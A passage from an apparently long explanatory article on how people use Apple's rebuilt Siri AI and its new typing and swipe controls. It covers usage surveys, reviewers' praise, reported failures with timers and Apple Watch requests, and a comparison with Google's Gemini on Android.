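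Cook also told analysts in January that most people with a supported iPhone were "actively leveraging" Apple Intelligence. As 9to5Mac pointed out, Cook didn't explain what counted as using it, and Apple doesn't publish the number of supported iPhones. He made the statement eight months before Siri AI, so it can't be evidence of how people use the new controls.

### What people use assistants for

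In July, the investor Gene Munster asked people on X how often they used Siri. Of 1,750 votes, 17% were for daily, 7% for weekly, 37% for rarely and 39% for never, according to MacDailyNews' *Daily usage of Siri among iPhone owners is currently 17%* (2026). The article presents these as figures for iPhone owners in the United States, but the poll included only people who saw it on X and chose to vote, so the true shares could be much higher or lower.

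Three in ten British adults used a digital assistant every day, according to *30% of Brits use digital assistants daily* (Shah, 2025), which draws on data from the polling company YouGov. Of those daily users, 55% used one on a phone, which is about one in six British adults. This is close to Munster's 17%, but the match may be a coincidence because the British figure includes every assistant, not just Siri.

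Among daily users, 68% used speakers, more than used phones. A swipe or a keyboard button on an iPhone doesn't help someone who mostly talks to a speaker.

YouGov found that Americans mainly use assistants for the weather (59%), music (51%), quick answers (47%) and timers or alarms (40%). Only 19% use one to control their homes, and 14% use one to shop. These figures cover Alexa and Google Assistant as well as Siri. The pattern has hardly changed since 2018, according to 9to5Mac's *Seven years later, people still haven’t changed how they use Siri*.

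The new controls suit some of these tasks better than others. Search or Ask works well for looking up a quick answer, especially with other people in the room. But saying "timer 10 minutes" is faster than swiping down and typing it. The more distinctive abilities, such as answering questions about a clause in a contract, are not among the common uses, perhaps because the assistants in these surveys were poor at them.

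### Would silence and visibility change that?

The best-known figure on embarrassment comes from a 2016 survey of 500 people in the United States by the research firm Creative Strategies. Almost all the iPhone owners (98%) had used Siri at least once, and 70% of respondents used it sometimes, but only 3% of the iPhone owners said they used it in public, according to Fortune (2016). 9to5Mac's *Survey finds that 98% have used Siri* (2016) reports that 62% used Siri in the car. Across all the voice assistants in the survey, use averaged 39% at home and 1.3% at work, where people also wanted to avoid disturbing colleagues.

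Fortune describes the 3% as people who use Siri in public, whereas 9to5Mac describes them as people who have ever done so. Fortune's reading is easier to believe, but either way the figure represents at most 15 people. Habits may also have changed since then, as wireless earphones have made it more common to see someone apparently talking to nobody.

It still makes sense that people use Siri differently in the car and at the office. In a car, speaking is the safest way to ask, and there may be nobody to overhear. People at a desk have their hands free and colleagues nearby, so if the new controls increase the use of Siri anywhere, it should be in places like offices and trains.

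People could already type to Siri silently before iOS 27, but the gesture for it was easy to miss. In June 2026, someone with an iPhone 16 Pro Max and an iPad wrote on Apple's support forum that they had switched on Type to Siri but couldn't get the keyboard to appear on either device (*Type to Siri keyboard not appearing on iPhone and iPad* (2026)). Nobody replied to the post, which described tapping the bottom of the screen. The gesture is a double tap, so the person may have tapped only once, or the feature may have been broken.

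This person already wanted to type to Siri and only needed to find the gesture, so a labelled prompt on the keyboard would have saved them the search. Visible controls should most help people who want to use a feature but don't know how to reach it.

The changes do less for people who have tried Siri and given up on it. The 64 replies to Munster's poll described Siri as a basic utility or a shortcut, and Munster concluded that people trusted it only with a few commands where a failure wouldn't matter much. According to PhoneArena, Siri ranked near the bottom in a YouGov survey of satisfaction with the ten largest AI assistants, conducted between March and July 2026. When PhoneArena asked readers which new ability they would try first, eight of the 20 who voted chose "None of them, I gave up on Siri years ago".

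Munster expects such people to give the rebuilt Siri another try. That is plausible, since they see a prompt for it above the keyboard every time they write an email. The prompt could also backfire, because it would stay there as a reminder if the second try went badly.

### Accounts from people who like it

Jain, an early fan of the swipe, tested it on whatever was on the screen. Siri picked out the emails from one sender in an open Gmail inbox and named the actors in a trailer for the new Spider-Man film. Jain had moved to Android because of iOS 26 and was now thinking of coming back.

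Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was just as pleased after more than a month with the beta. Christoffel uses AI mainly in place of a search engine and suspects that the average iPhone owner does too. If so, combining search and Siri in one field suits that habit well.

After the release, the podcaster podfeet (2026) described a useful typed question in *Siri Successes and Failures*. While recording a video about a free app called Blip, podfeet vaguely remembered donating to it and typed "did I ever donate money to support Blip" rather than saying it aloud, which would have put the question on the recording. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate.

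Siri also found the date when podfeet could collect two Apple HomeViews (home devices) from a shop. For that question, podfeet used the wake phrase. People like Siri AI largely because it can search their own information, and it can do this however they ask.

In July, a MacStories reviewer called Siri AI "a much better Siri" and predicted that it would probably be a massive success, but it supported too few third-party apps for the reviewer's own work.

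All these accounts come from people who write or talk about technology, and most describe the first weeks with something new, so the habits they report may not last. In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, the writer recalls using Siri so much in 2011 that the family joked about a girlfriend, then almost stopping once the novelty wore off. Each later round of new features brought the writer back until boredom set in again.

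### Timers, reminders and other requests that fail

The harshest account, davep's *Siri is broken*, posted on 24 September, is about simple requests. davep sets timers and reminders every day by lifting an Apple Watch and speaking to it. Before the upgrade, davep reports, the watch handled the speech itself and responded almost instantly. With the new Siri, most requests failed, and those that succeeded took about 20 seconds. Sometimes Siri replied that the main device wasn't available, although the iPhone was in davep's pocket. At other times it kept spinning until the request failed. Requests on the iPhone failed too.

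Raising a wrist and asking Siri for a timer already takes only a few seconds, so even a perfect new control could save only a second or two, far less than the extra wait adds. When the request fails, the user has to set the timer by hand. Someone who lowers their wrist before the request fails may not realize that no timer is running until their food is overcooked.

Turning on Siri AI to get the iPhone's new controls can also change Siri on a paired Apple Watch. According to Apple, a watch that supports Apple Intelligence uses the same version of Siri as its iPhone. The owner of such a watch apparently can't use the swipe on the phone while keeping the older Siri on the watch.

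podfeet had better luck, but not consistently. On long walks, Siri usually created a reminder when asked, but sometimes it insisted that podfeet unlock the iPhone first, with no pattern to when. It usually sent messages through the Telegram app and then began refusing. A command to open the garage door took five to ten seconds to go through, and to get that far podfeet had to keep holding the watch's crown for a full second after speaking.

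*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) describes Siri sometimes failing to respond after it opens. Persaud sees the bubble, asks a question and gets silence, often enough to call it a trend. Persaud still finds Siri useful when it answers, and had it confirm the dates and place of a holiday from old emails in seconds.

*Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collects complaints from Reddit. One shopper had Siri tick items off a grocery list and then read out what was left. At home, the shopper found that Siri had skipped some items, and it gave the same incomplete answer in repeated tests. Others couldn't get Siri to turn on the lights or understand their accents. These complaints don't show how common the faults are, because people are more likely to post about a bad experience than an uneventful one. The favourable reviews don't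 show that the faults are rare, either.

Typing could help people whose accents Siri mishears. It also avoids accidental requests, like one that podfeet triggered by reading an old blog post aloud during a live show. The sarcastic line "Gee thanks, Siri, great job" prompted a HomePod mini, Apple's small speaker, to answer that it was nice to be appreciated.

But the newer methods have faults too. On podfeet's Mac, opening Siri with Command and the space bar interfered with TextExpander, an app that turns abbreviations into longer text. TextExpander pasted whatever was on the clipboard instead of the longer text. This didn't happen when podfeet opened the Siri app. On the iPhone, people complain that they get Siri when they swipe to see their notifications.

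Some faults have gone away. On podfeet's Mac, selecting an old conversation in the Siri app made other apps' windows pop up until macOS 27.2. The accounts come from different people on different dates, so they can't show whether Siri AI became more reliable overall during the autumn.

### Compared with Gemini on Android

Much of this was familiar to Android users. In 2024, Google let them open its assistant Gemini over another app by holding the power button or saying "Hey Google", then tap a button to ask about the screen. Holding the side button to open Siri AI is almost the same action, but Android has no close match for the swipe.

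Android's nearest equivalent to the Ask Siri command is Circle to Search, another Google feature from 2024. The user holds the bar or button at the bottom of the screen and draws a circle around something to look it up. This works on anything visible, including part of a picture, whereas Ask Siri needs an item with a menu but can take a document the user hasn't opened. Jain often used both Google features on a OnePlus phone and regarded Siri's ability to understand what's on the screen as Apple catching up.

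Users of the 2024 version of Gemini tapped a button to share their screen with it, while Jain only had to ask Siri AI a question that referred to the screen. Apple's approach saves a step, but tapping a button makes it clearer to users that the assistant is about to receive what is on their screen.

On the keyboard, too, Apple was partly catching up with Google, as Gurman's May report noted.

Persaud found that Gemini responded more reliably when called. When Persaud spoke to an Apple Watch, Siri would answer on a nearby iPhone instead, sometimes even one in the next room, and the only way to avoid this was to hold the watch's crown. Sometimes the watch didn't respond even with no iPhone nearby, and Persaud ended up shouting "Hey Siri!" at it in the street. Gemini was better at telling whether Persaud was addressing a Pixel Watch or a Pixel phone, and it rarely failed to start.
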